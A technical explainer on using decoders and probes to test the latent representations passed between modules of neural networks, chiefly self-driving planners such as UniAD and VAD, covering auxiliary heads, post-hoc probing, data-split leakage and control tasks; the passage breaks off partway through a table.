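# Decoding the intermediate representations of modular neural networks for testing and inspection

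## Modules, latent representations and the reasons for decoding them

A modular neural network consists of parts, called modules, that each have their own inputs, outputs and job. For example, one module might be an image encoder and another a planner that chooses a vehicle's path. A module boundary is the point where one module's output becomes the next module's input. This output is often an array of numbers that people cannot interpret directly, called a latent representation, or latent. A decoder is another model that converts a latent into a form people or test software can check, such as a position in metres, an image, a list of objects or a sentence. Engineers build decoders when they need to test or inspect a module whose output is illegible.

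### Where latents occur

Older self-driving software passes readable data between its modules. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving systems one module at a time, divides them into perception, prediction, planning and control, as do the Apollo and Autoware systems. Perception detects nearby cars and pedestrians, prediction estimates how they will move, and planning uses both to compute a path. The list of detected objects is a structured representation, meaning an intermediate output expressed in terms people understand. One entry might be "pedestrian, 12 m ahead, 3 m to the right, walking at 1.4 m/s".

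Many newer designs keep the modules but drop the list. A perception module turns camera images into a grid of features covering the ground around the car, as seen from above. A predictor and a planner both take this grid as input, and the planner outputs a path. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes such bird's-eye-view grids as the established link between perception and planning. The grids are large, and their numbers don't come with labels such as "pedestrian". In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a deliberately simple planner whose grid has 128 by 128 cells and 256 numbers per cell, or about 4.2 million numbers for a single moment.

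A latent can also be smaller and represent a single object. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a Waymo research system that computes an "object vector" for each object in the scene. The system learns the vector's format during training, so programmers do not choose its attributes.

The same arrangement also appears outside driving. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes a world model as consisting mainly of an encoder and a predictor. The encoder maps an observation, such as a camera frame, to a latent state $s_t$. The predictor takes $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and outputs the next latent state, $s_{t+1}$. A planner then runs many candidate sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted states are closest to a goal. The whole search can take place in latent space, so there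 is no image of a predicted future unless someone decodes the latent states.

Models that answer questions about pictures join two modules, an image encoder and a language model. The robot controller π0.5, the subject of *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), is built on a model of this type. It takes an image, the robot's readings of its own body and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Du, Wang and colleagues showed in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) that language-model agents can also send each other hidden states instead of text.

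### Why designers pass latents, and what it costs

Reducing a scene to a list of detected objects discards evidence. Suppose a detector gives a shape behind a parked van a 45% chance of being a pedestrian, and the system keeps only detections above 50%. The planner then receives no information about the shape. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) identifies two other steps that discard evidence. Non-maximum suppression keeps the best of several overlapping boxes and deletes the others. Hard association commits the system to treating a box in this frame and a box in the last one as the same object. Later modules process any mistake made at these steps as if it were correct. A latent can pass on the weak evidence and some of the uncertainty about it.

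The other reason is that passing latents between modules lets developers train the whole system on the quality of the path. Networks learn by backpropagation, which measures the error of the final output and works backwards to compute how a small change in each weight would have altered that error. These derivatives are the gradients, and a threshold cuts them off. Raising the detector's 45% to 46% changes nothing in the list, so the derivative is zero, and the planner's error yields no correction for the perception module. If the perception module passes on a latent instead, the gradient can flow back through it. In a classical pipeline, the modules have different training targets. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, note that perception developers pursue average detection precision while planning aims at safety and comfort. A detector may raise its score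 by getting better at finding distant parked cars without improving any path.

A latent can carry more information than an object list, but the encoder still compresses its input, and the encoder's training determines which information it keeps. The latent, like the list, may omit a pedestrian, and nobody will notice because there is no list to inspect.

The main drawback of latent representations is that they are hard to test. For an object list, a tester can write a specification, such as "report every pedestrian within 40 m, with a position error under half a metre", run the perception module alone on recorded images and count the failures. A tester can't write such a specification for 4.2 million unlabelled numbers. Storing a "correct" latent for comparison doesn't help either, because a network retrained from a different random start will generally produce different numbers for the same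 scene and may drive just as well. For the same reason, modules are no longer interchangeable, and Wang and colleagues observe that replacing one may force developers to retrain the entire system. They also list heavier computation and a greater need for data as drawbacks.

According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), formal verification of these driving networks is much less developed than benchmark testing, and benchmark scores still make up most of the public evidence for their safety. Some developers use both learned and structured interfaces. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which learned embeddings connect the components and structured outputs are used for validation.

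### Five uses of a decoder

Decoding gives the tester back something to compare with a specification. What the decoder has to output depends on the purpose.

| Use | Question | Output needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance check | How large is this module's error? | A quantity or label in the same units as a known true value, such as a position in metres |
| Uncertainty estimation | How likely is this output to be wrong? | A probability, a range or a failure score, which the tester compares with the failures that occur |
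| Plausibility test | Could this scene exist? | Objects, positions and speeds precise enough for rules, such as "no two cars occupy the same space" |
| Visualisation | What does the latent look like in familiar terms? | An image or map for a person to view |
| Analysis of content | Which quantities does the latent contain, and in what form? | A score for each quantity, showing how well a decoder predicts it |

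In practice, these uses differ in whether they need true values. A performance check on the pedestrian's position requires the real position, from a map, a laser scan or a simulator. A plausibility test does not, so it can run on the road, where the real position is unknown. Uncertainty estimates can also be used during operation, but they require examples of success and failure collected beforehand.

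For visualisation, Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, trained a decoder to rebuild the input image from one layer of an image classifier. They compared the result with the reconstruction from an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and rebuild images. The classifier's layer has probably discarded any detail that appears only in the autoencoder's reconstruction. *InversionView* (2024) analyses content by examining the set of inputs that lead to nearly the same activation. The activation has lost any information that varies freely within that set.

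The commonest tool for analysis is the probe, a small decoder that predicts one chosen quantity from a latent. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the method for language models, where researchers use it to look for linguistic properties. A linear probe for a single number such as speed has the form

$$\hat{y} = w^\top z + b,$$

where $z$ is the latent and $\hat{y}$ the predicted speed. The tester fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on scenes with known speeds, while the network itself stays frozen, that is, unchanged by further training. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in true speeds that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0.

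### Present, recoverable and used

Suppose a decoder outputs 1.4 m/s for a pedestrian at the kerb, and the pedestrian is walking at 1.4 m/s. The match does not show that the car takes the pedestrian's speed into account. The speed is present if the latent contains it, recoverable if a decoder can read it, and used only if altering it in the latent changes what the planner does. Any one test of recoverability shows only whether that particular decoder can read the speed.

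The answers can come apart in every direction. Imagine four versions of the car's network, in a town where pedestrians cross to the left and to the right equally often and at the same range of speeds:

- The perception module receives one still frame at a time. Leaving aside clues from posture, the latent contains positions and no speeds. A decoder will output a speed anyway, and because most people walk at much the same pace, the number will often be nearly right.
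- The latent contains sideways velocity, +1.4 for a person walking right and −1.4 for a person walking left. Speed is present, since dropping the minus sign gives it. A linear probe for speed nevertheless scores 0: any line that fits the people walking right is wrong for those walking left, and the best compromise is a flat line at the average. A decoder with one hidden layer can recover the speed.
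- The latent contains speed as a plain number, and a linear probe reads it to within 0.1 m/s. The planner gives that number a weight of zero and brakes according to distance alone. A tester who changes 1.4 to 5 in the latent sees exactly the same path.
- The latent contains signed velocity, and the planner drops the sign internally and brakes whenever the result exceeds 1 m/s. A tester with only a linear probe would report that the latent has no speed information, although speed determines when the car brakes.

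Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the difference between present and recoverable into mathematics. Their illustration is an encrypted message. By the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, the message reveals a great deal about the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless. They therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted decoders:

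$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

$X$ is the latent and $Y$ is the quantity of interest. The term $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gives to the true value) that any decoder in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach with access to $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest without it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's measure, which corresponds to "present". If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear functions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the formula gives the linear probe's $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of $Y$.

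The definition also explains that a perception module is useful because its latent can make information about the pedestrian far easier to extract than it is from the camera images. The latent never contains more Shannon information about the pedestrian than the images do, because computation cannot add any.

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a representation lacks the information sought. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They passed the cart's true state through an invertible nonlinear function, which preserves all the information. A linear decoder recovered the state poorly, but a nonlinear decoder recovered it with an $R^2$ of 1.

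The difference between information that can be decoded from a latent and information the network uses matters more for testing. Many driving networks decode their latents into depth maps or detected objects, but Chen and colleagues found that in most of them these outputs have no explicit effect on the driving decision. Li and colleagues fed blank images to VAD, a published driving network that also receives the car's own speed. Perception broke down completely, but the planned path barely changed. When they set the speed input to 100 m/s, the paths became wildly impractical. The network could rely on speed partly because 73.9% of the recordings showed cars driving straight ahead, where holding the current speed and direction is usually enough. *GGDriver* (2026) reports that benchmarks have since moved to scoring driving quality, so the result is weak evidence about current planners. It does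 show that a network can score well on perception even when perception hardly affects its path.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), Huang and Chang report both kinds of mismatch in a single network. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes one vector per patch, to count squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch containing an object gave the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those vectors between images did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same swap changed the answer. The images were tiny and artificial, and the vectors lay inside one module, but the same reasoning applies at a module boundary.

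A navigation robot in *LCLA* (2026) comes close to the fourth imaginary car. Linear probes for the distance and position of the goal scored near zero on its latent. Yet 84.3% of the time, the frozen action module steered in the same direction with that latent as with one containing the exact geometry. The match was loose, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 for the two wheel commands, but the robot was using information in the latent that the probes had missed.

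Similar probe scores do not imply similar performance either. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working versions of a world model on a block-pushing task. Their probe scores differed by at most about 0.03 in $R^2$, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

Information can also be correct and used without any demonstrable benefit. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write down facts about a driving scene, such as the state of the traffic light. They then checked whether each fact was right, whether it changed the path and whether the change helped. A rule that rejected paths contradicting the facts raised the driving score by 2.4 points on a hard benchmark. A control that altered the same frames without using the facts came within 2.0 points of the rule's score, a difference that could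 be due to chance.

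## Decoders trained together with the network

An auxiliary head is a decoder that developers train together with the network to get readable output at a module boundary. Its errors therefore also change the latent. Developers train a post-hoc decoder later, while the network's weights stay frozen. An auxiliary head usually makes the latent easier to read, but the resulting network differs from the one the same training would have produced without the head.

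### The joint loss

With one auxiliary head, training minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(p(z),\,y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{dec}}\big(g(z),\,s\big), \qquad z = f_\theta(x).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the encoder with weights $\theta$, $x$ the camera images and $z$ the latent. The planner $p$ turns $z$ into a path, and the task loss compares this path with the path $y$ that a human driver took. The head $g$ turns the same $z$ into, say, a pedestrian's position, and the decoding loss compares it with the true position $s$. $\lambda$ sets how much decoding errors count. A network with several heads has one decoding loss term for each.

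The encoder's weights receive the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial z} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{dec}}}{\partial z}\right)\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first term in the bracket moves the latent towards better paths, and the second moves it towards better decoding. With a post-hoc decoder, the second term does not reach the encoder.

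Suppose that pedestrians' speeds seldom affect the recorded paths. The task loss then does little to make the encoder keep speed in the latent. A head that predicts speed makes an error whenever speed is missing, so training changes the encoder until the latent contains it. The head also affects how the latent represents speed. In the earlier example of a latent with signed velocity, a linear head for speed would push the encoder to represent speed without the sign.

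The two losses can conflict if the latent has too little room. Take a latent of one number, with a task loss of $(z-a)^2$ and a decoding loss of $(z-b)^2$. The joint loss is lowest at

$$z = \frac{a + \lambda b}{1 + \lambda},$$

which is the planner's ideal value $a$ for $\lambda = 0$ and halfway between the two for $\lambda = 1$. A second number in the latent would remove the conflict, because the encoder could then supply $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. But then the planner and the head would also depend on different numbers, and a test of the head would reveal nothing about the planner.

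### Heads in driving networks

In *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a simple version for a driving simulator. Their encoder combines camera and laser-scanner data into a single latent of 8 × 8 × 1,024 numbers, which a planner turns into four future positions of the car. Four heads decode the same latent into a bird's-eye-view map of the road, a map of other road users and their next movements, the state of traffic lights and stop signs, and the weather. The planner never receives the decoded outputs, so the heads can affect driving only through the gradient during training.

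Leaving out any one of the four heads lowered the network's driving score in the simulator, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The network scored 86.8 with all four heads, 74.6 without the map head, 75.9 without the road-user head, 78.8 without the weather head and 81.5 without the traffic-rule head. The mistakes also matched the missing head. Red-light violations doubled without the traffic-rule head, and collisions with vehicles nearly doubled without the road-user head. The weather result is less impressive because Sun and colleagues had programmed the other drivers to be cautious in rain and fog.

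UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced, connects the decoded tasks to one another. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls it a turning point because it organises perception and prediction around the final path. Its modules communicate through queries. A query is a vector that collects information from other vectors by attention, a weighted average in which better matches get more weight. UniAD works as follows:

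1. An encoder turns images from several cameras into a bird's-eye-view grid of features.
2. The tracking module assigns a query to each object. The query collects information from the grid, a head decodes it into a box, and the query carries over to the next frame to follow the object.
3. The mapping module does the same for lanes, dividers and crossings.
4. The motion module combines the object and map queries and decodes several possible future paths for each object. One extra query represents the car itself.
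5. The occupancy module predicts which cells around the car other road users will occupy over the next few seconds.
6. The planner adds a command such as "turn left" to the car's own query, collects more information from the grid and decodes a path. A final optimisation then moves the path away from cells that the occupancy module marks as occupied.

Most of what passes between modules is therefore latent, and the boxes and lanes are decoded from it. Hu and colleagues chose queries over boxes partly because queries reduce the effect of upstream mistakes. They found training more stable when they trained tracking and mapping first, for 6 epochs, and then all modules together for 20.

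VAD, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*, replaces the occupancy map with lines. It has 300 queries for road users and 100 for map elements, and its heads decode them into positions, future paths, lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings. The planner's query collects information from the road-user queries and then from the map queries. The joint loss has six terms:

$$L = \omega_1 L_{\text{map}} + \omega_2 L_{\text{mot}} + \omega_3 L_{\text{col}} + \omega_4 L_{\text{bd}} + \omega_5 L_{\text{dir}} + \omega_6 L_{\text{imi}}.$$

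The first two are decoding losses for the map and for road users' attributes and motion, and the last compares the planned path with the human driver's. The middle three compare the planned path with the decoded scene and penalise paths that come too close to another road user or the road boundary, or that point in a different direction from the lane. For a gap $d$ to another vehicle, the collision penalty is $\max(0, \delta - d)$, where $\delta$ is 1.5 m sideways and 3 m lengthways. A path that passes 1 m beside a vehicle receives a penalty of 0.5. These penalties apply only in training, so VAD does not check its path against the decoded scene while driving.

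The gap depends on both the path and the decoded vehicle, so a network could lower the penalty by decoding the vehicle further away. A builder can prevent this by blocking the gradient from the penalty to the head. Otherwise, only the decoding loss discourages the network from misplacing the vehicle.

### What the heads do for planning

Hu and colleagues compared versions of UniAD on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The test is open-loop, which means that it compares each planned path with the recording and the other road users do not react to the car.

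| Version of UniAD | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without heads | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Separate heads on shared features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion connected to the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| The same, plus occupancy | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Separate heads made planning slightly worse than no heads, an example of negative transfer. Planning improved only when the planner received the modules' queries, and most of the drop in collisions came with the occupancy module. That module also supplies the map for the final path correction, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from a better latent representation.

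Li and colleagues tested UniAD's published weights and found that this correction reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate at which paths crossed the kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%. The optimisation uses decoded road users but not decoded road edges, so it can steer the car off the road to avoid a vehicle.

In VAD, the three penalties lowered the collision rate from 0.28% to 0.22% and the path error from 0.76 m to 0.72 m. These differences are small, and Jiang and colleagues report only one figure per version, without showing how much results vary across repeated training runs.

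Li and colleagues also added a map head to their own simple planner. The average path error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%, while kerb crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%. As a control, they started the planner from the same map-trained weights but left out the head. All three measures improved, so the starting weights did not cause the damage. With the map head, collisions rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches but fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns. Turns are harder to drive but make up only about 13% of the test scenes, so the average collision rate does not show this improvement.

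Planning can also improve while the heads' scores fall. *DriveMamba* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that processes road-user, map and planning queries together in one stack of layers, with the decoding losses applied after every layer. When Su and colleagues deepened the stack from 3 layers to 12, the driving score in a simulator rose from 51.1 to 66.5, while the detection score fell from 34.8 to 33.1 and the mapping score from 50.3 to 46.6 (both average precision, out of 100).

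They attribute this to the deeper network specialising in the parts of the scene that matter for the path. A second measurement supports this explanation. For objects and lanes within 5 m of the human driver's path, detection rose from 48.6 to 55.1 and mapping from 64.7 to 72.2. A builder checking whether a head is good enough for planning should therefore also score it near the path.

The driving scores came from a small set of simulated routes and the perception scores from real recordings, so the main comparison is between measurements of different drives. But Su and colleagues saw a similar divergence on the real recordings alone. When they changed the order in which the network processes queries from a horizontal sweep to one that starts near the planned path, the detection score fell from 31.9 to 26.0 while the collision rate improved from 0.21% to 0.17%.

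### Accurate heads, unaffected planners

The main weakness of auxiliary heads is that a head can be accurate while the planner relies on other parts of the latent. The joint loss rewards good decoding and good paths but does not require both to come from the same numbers. A large latent can hold separate copies of a pedestrian's position for the head and the planner, each in a different form. If fog corrupts only the planner's copy, the object list still shows the pedestrian, but the car does not brake.

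Li and colleagues' experiment with blank images, mentioned earlier, indicates how far the two can diverge in a version of VAD whose planner receives the car's speed.

| Input to VAD | Detection score | Mapping score | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| Images with simulated rain | 29.1 | 13.0 | 0.45 m | 0.29% |
| Blank images | 0 | 0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
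| Normal images, speed halved | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.19 m | 1.71% |

A tester who monitored only the heads would have flagged the rain, which hardly changed the planning scores, and missed the false speed, which made the planned path badly wrong. Even with blank images, the path error was smaller than the 0.72 m of a VAD version that had working cameras but no speed input to its planner. Because nuScenes is mostly straight driving, these numbers overstate the problem for networks trained on harder data. This mismatch between the heads' outputs and the quality of the plan can occur in any network whose planner receives information that the heads do not cover.

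A builder can find many of these sources in the architecture. VAD's planner receives road-user queries, map queries, a command and, in this version, speed. UniAD's planner also takes information directly from the grid, bypassing all the heads. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which tracking misses objects but the planned path remains reasonable. They consider this a strength, and it is one for driving, but it means testers can't conclude that the planner had no information about an object just because the object is missing from the tracking output.

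Closing the extra routes would tie the planner more closely to the heads, but a planner that receives only decoded objects loses the advantages of a latent. If it still receives queries, they can contain information that the heads don't decode. Sun and colleagues tried to measure how much the planner and the heads use the same information by giving each its own weights over the latent's 1,024 channels. The planner's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the road-user head's and 0.22 with the traffic-rule head's (1 would mean the same proportions). But removing the traffic-rule head had doubled the red-light violations, so low overlap is weak evidence that a head doesn't matter. Replacement tests, covered in a later section, measure the planner's dependence directly.

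### The dispute over structured outputs

Developers of self-driving cars disagree about how much readable output a deployed system needs. In Waymo's mixed design, the sensor encoder produces objects and semantic attributes alongside the embeddings, and gradients flow through the whole model during training. Waymo said in December 2025 that it includes the structured outputs to support validation while the car drives, efficient simulation at very large scale, and verifiable feedback for evaluation and reinforcement learning.

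In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argued against using a single network from pixels to steering because its decisions are hard to understand. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer, partly AI, that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar".

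Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that instead use networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. One good reason to omit heads is that they need labelled boxes and lanes, which are expensive, while a planner can learn from recorded driving alone. Li and colleagues' planner without heads had a lower path error than UniAD and VAD when none of the three received the car's speed (0.55 m against 1.03 m and 1.25 m), though it crossed the kerb most often. A fixed list of object types also leaves out anything its designers didn't foresee. Waymo accepts part of this argument and has moved from many specialised modules to a few large models, so that data rather than human assumptions determine what is relevant.

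The two camps may be closer than the phrase "end-to-end" suggests. A system can be trained as a whole on the quality of its path and still decode objects along the way, as UniAD and VAD do. A network that goes directly from cameras to steering can also have heads that engineers use for training or debugging. In 2022 Hu and colleagues listed Tesla among the companies whose networks had several task heads on shared features, although that is weak evidence about its current system. The difference between the designs is whether a separate check on the car uses structured outputs and can overrule the planner.

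Public evidence on that point is limited. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that record reflects its sensors, maps, models and checks together, and Waymo doesn't compare the system with and without structured outputs in either of its posts. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo favours suit a company with its head start.

A simulator result gives some support to run-time checks. InterFuser, a driving network with decoded intermediate outputs, scored 91.8 with a hand-written safety controller that uses those outputs. When Sun and colleagues replaced that controller with a standard one, the score fell to 79.5. The gap may partly reflect the general quality of the two controllers. If a check relies on the same encoder as the planner and that encoder misses a pedestrian, both the path and the object list will be wrong, whichever controller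 is used.

### Decoding activations back to inputs

All the heads described so far need labels. Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, instead used the network's own input as the target, which is always available. They began by comparing neural networks with ordinary software. A variable in a program has a type and a meaning, so a programmer can trace it back to the inputs, write an assertion such as "speed must not be negative", and pass it to another function. The closest equivalent in a neural network is an activation, the output of one layer, but a programmer can't do any of these things just from knowing that an activation is 0.37.

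Their Decodable Neural Network is a classifier $f$ with a decoder $g$ that rebuilds the input image from every layer. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective for a network with $n$ layers is

$$L = -\log p\big(y \mid f(x)\big) - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log p\big(x \mid g(h_l)\big),$$

where $h_l$ is the activation of layer $l$, $y$ the correct label and $\beta$ the weight of the decoding loss. All layers share one decoder. In one example the network wrongly decides that a man in a photograph is not wearing a hat, and in the images decoded from successive layers the hat gradually disappears. An engineer can therefore see roughly where the classification goes wrong.

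A decoded activation has the same format as an input, so the classifier can process it again. Wu and colleagues built a recursive version on this idea. It decodes a randomly chosen layer, feeds the resulting image back into $f$, picks a layer again, and continues to a depth $D$. Its loss is

$$L = -\log p\big(y \mid f(x)\big) - \sum_{d=1}^{D}\alpha^{d}\Big[\log p\big(y \mid f(\hat{x}_d)\big) + \beta \log p\big(x \mid \hat{x}_d\big)\Big],$$

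where $\hat{x}_d$ is the $d$-th decoded image and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rounds. The first term in the bracket matters because the basic version only requires a decoded image to resemble the original. The recursive version also trains the classifier to give it the correct label.

Each sequence of layer choices acts as a slightly different classifier. With 8 layers and a depth of 8 there are about 17 million of them in a single set of weights. To estimate uncertainty, Wu and colleagues sample some of these classifiers and compute the entropy of their votes,

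$$U(x) = -\sum_{c}\hat{p}_c \log \hat{p}_c,$$

where $\hat{p}_c$ is the share of votes for class $c$. If all ten sampled classifiers vote "hat", $U$ is 0. It is 0.33 for a vote of nine to one and 0.69 for an even split.

The table compares this score with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and compares the resulting predictions, and with an ensemble of separately trained networks. AUROC is the chance that a random misclassified image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correctly classified one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three values in each cell are for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of celebrities.

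| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 97.1 / 87.7 / 90.8 | – |
| Recursive decodable network | 97.5 / 88.1 / 90.8 | 0.869 / 0.795 / 0.692 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.3 / 78.6 / 87.8 | 0.878 / 0.818 / 0.657 |
| Ensemble | 97.6 / 88.4 / 90.9 | 0.531 / 0.559 / 0.605 |

The decodable network predicts its own errors about as well as dropout does, without dropout's loss of accuracy. The ensemble's poor result may be partly due to the scoring, which counts the members' votes but not their confidence. Detecting unfamiliar inputs was harder. Wu and colleagues left all photographs of people in hats out of training, then tested whether they could be detected as unfamiliar. The decodable network reached an AUROC of 0.604, which is better than guessing but far too low for a safety monitor. The alternatives scored between 0.51 and 0.53.

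Decoded activations can also serve as input to a different network, the use that comes closest to a software assertion. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise beards and passed its decoded activations to a second, already trained classifier for baldness. An extra loss term penalised the first network whenever the second could tell from the decoded image whether the person was bald. In a standard network, the F1 score, which combines missed beards and false alarms, was 0.338 for bald people and 0.438 for others. With the extra loss term, the scores rose to 0.461 and 0.501, and the gap between the two groups narrowed.

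This success may have been misleading, since the decoder might have learned to produce images that fool the baldness classifier while the activations still contained information about baldness. To check, Wu and colleagues froze the network and trained a small linear head to predict baldness from its last hidden layer. The head reached an F1 of 0.108, compared with 0.383 for a standard network. The low score makes this explanation less likely, although a nonlinear decoder might have recovered more information.

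The experiments used small classifiers, mostly on small images, and did not include a multi-module system. On two speech datasets, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Training is also slow because each step runs the decoder and passes gradients back through it. One pass through the celebrity photographs took 522 seconds instead of 83. The method can be used only when the network can still be trained from the start.

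## Fitting a decoder to a finished network

Testers often have to examine a network they can't retrain, because another company supplied it or training costs too much. Fitting a post-hoc decoder requires only recorded latents and the matching true values. It leaves the network unchanged, so the results apply to the exact version in use.

### The procedure

1. Choose the module boundary and the exact tensor (array of numbers) that the next module receives there.
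2. Choose the target, such as a pedestrian's position in metres relative to the car, and a source of true values.
3. Run the network on recorded or simulated episodes. For each frame, store the latent together with the true value at that moment.
4. Divide the episodes into training, validation and test sets, keeping all frames of an episode in the same set.
5. Keep the network frozen. Stored latents guarantee this, because fitting then never runs the encoder. Otherwise, block the gradient at the latent.
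6. Fit the decoder on the training set, and use the validation set to choose its size, learning rate and stopping point.
7. Measure the error on the test set, once.

It is easy to fit a decoder to the wrong tensor without noticing. In *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an encoder condenses an image into 192 numbers, and a small projection network turns these into 192 different numbers for the predictor. Both arrays have the same shape, so a decoder fitted to the encoder's output would run without an error, but it would describe a vector that the predictor never receives.

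Their predictor also receives the latents of the three most recent images together. The difference between two latents can reveal how fast a robot's hand is moving, even though no single image does. A tester therefore has to give the decoder all three latents to find out what speed information reaches the predictor.

The true values need similar care. If a car drives at 15 m/s and the labels lag the images by a tenth of a second, the labelled positions of parked cars are off by 1.5 m, and the tester may wrongly attribute the error to the latent. Angles are better represented by their sine and cosine, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. Any rescaling should use averages from the training set only.

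Ideally, the test episodes are also new to the network, since an encoder may produce cleaner latents for images it trained on. For this reason, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) fitted and scored their decoders in *H-JEPA* on a separate set of recordings.

### What leaks when the split is by frame

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm between frames taken a tenth of a second apart. If one frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set, a decoder can memorise the pedestrian's position in the first and be only 14 cm off in the second. The test error will then be low even if the decoder fails on pedestrians outside the training set.

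Frames from the same episode also share a background, lighting and objects, which latents can strongly reflect. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, Chen and colleagues gave each episode its own background photograph. The latents of an existing world model, LeWorldModel, then clustered by episode, even though the arm and cube moved. A decoder could use such clusters to memorise the average cube position for each background.

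Their probing data consisted of 10,000 episodes of 8 frames each, split into 7,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. If they had split individual frames at random in the same proportions, the chance that a test frame had none of the other seven frames from its episode in the training set would have been $0.3^7$, or about 1 in 4,600. Almost every test latent would then have had a near neighbour with a known answer.

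When the data were split by episode, the probe's error for the cube's position rose from 1.3 cm with the plain background to 10.5 cm with the photographs. For the robot's hand, it rose from 2.7 cm to 13.0 cm. Splitting by frame would probably have hidden part of this increase.

Even when each episode is kept whole, closely related episodes can end up in both the training and test sets. For another task, Chen and colleagues created extra recordings by restarting human-chosen demonstrations partway through and adding noise to the actions. They kept each variation in the same set as its source. In driving, several recordings may show the same junction, so a decoder that has to work in new places needs a test set recorded in places absent from its training data. Margins of error should also use the episode as the unit, because 12,000 test frames from 1,500 episodes contain much less independent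 evidence than 12,000 separate scenes would.

### The size of the decoder

A linear probe that reads a three-dimensional position from a latent of 192 numbers has 579 adjustable weights. Adding one hidden layer of 512 units raises this to about 100,000. Larger decoders can find information encoded in more complicated forms, but their success is harder to interpret.

If a linear probe succeeds, a weighted sum is enough to extract the information, and the first layer of the next module could compute the same sum. A large decoder, however, may compute the answer itself. If an "encoder" passed the camera image on unchanged, a large decoder could still learn to locate pedestrians, but it would be doing the work of a perception module. The tester would learn only that the encoder had not destroyed the image.

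A linear probe can still be large. For the 4.2-million-number bird's-eye-view grid described earlier, it would need 4.2 million weights per output. With 50,000 training frames, it could generally fit any set of labels, including random ones. A common remedy is to apply the same small probe to every cell, which takes 257 weights for a cell of 256 numbers.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They studied ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The real task was to choose each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 options.

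The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses it at every occurrence of that word. For example, "dog" might always get tag 17. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
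|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
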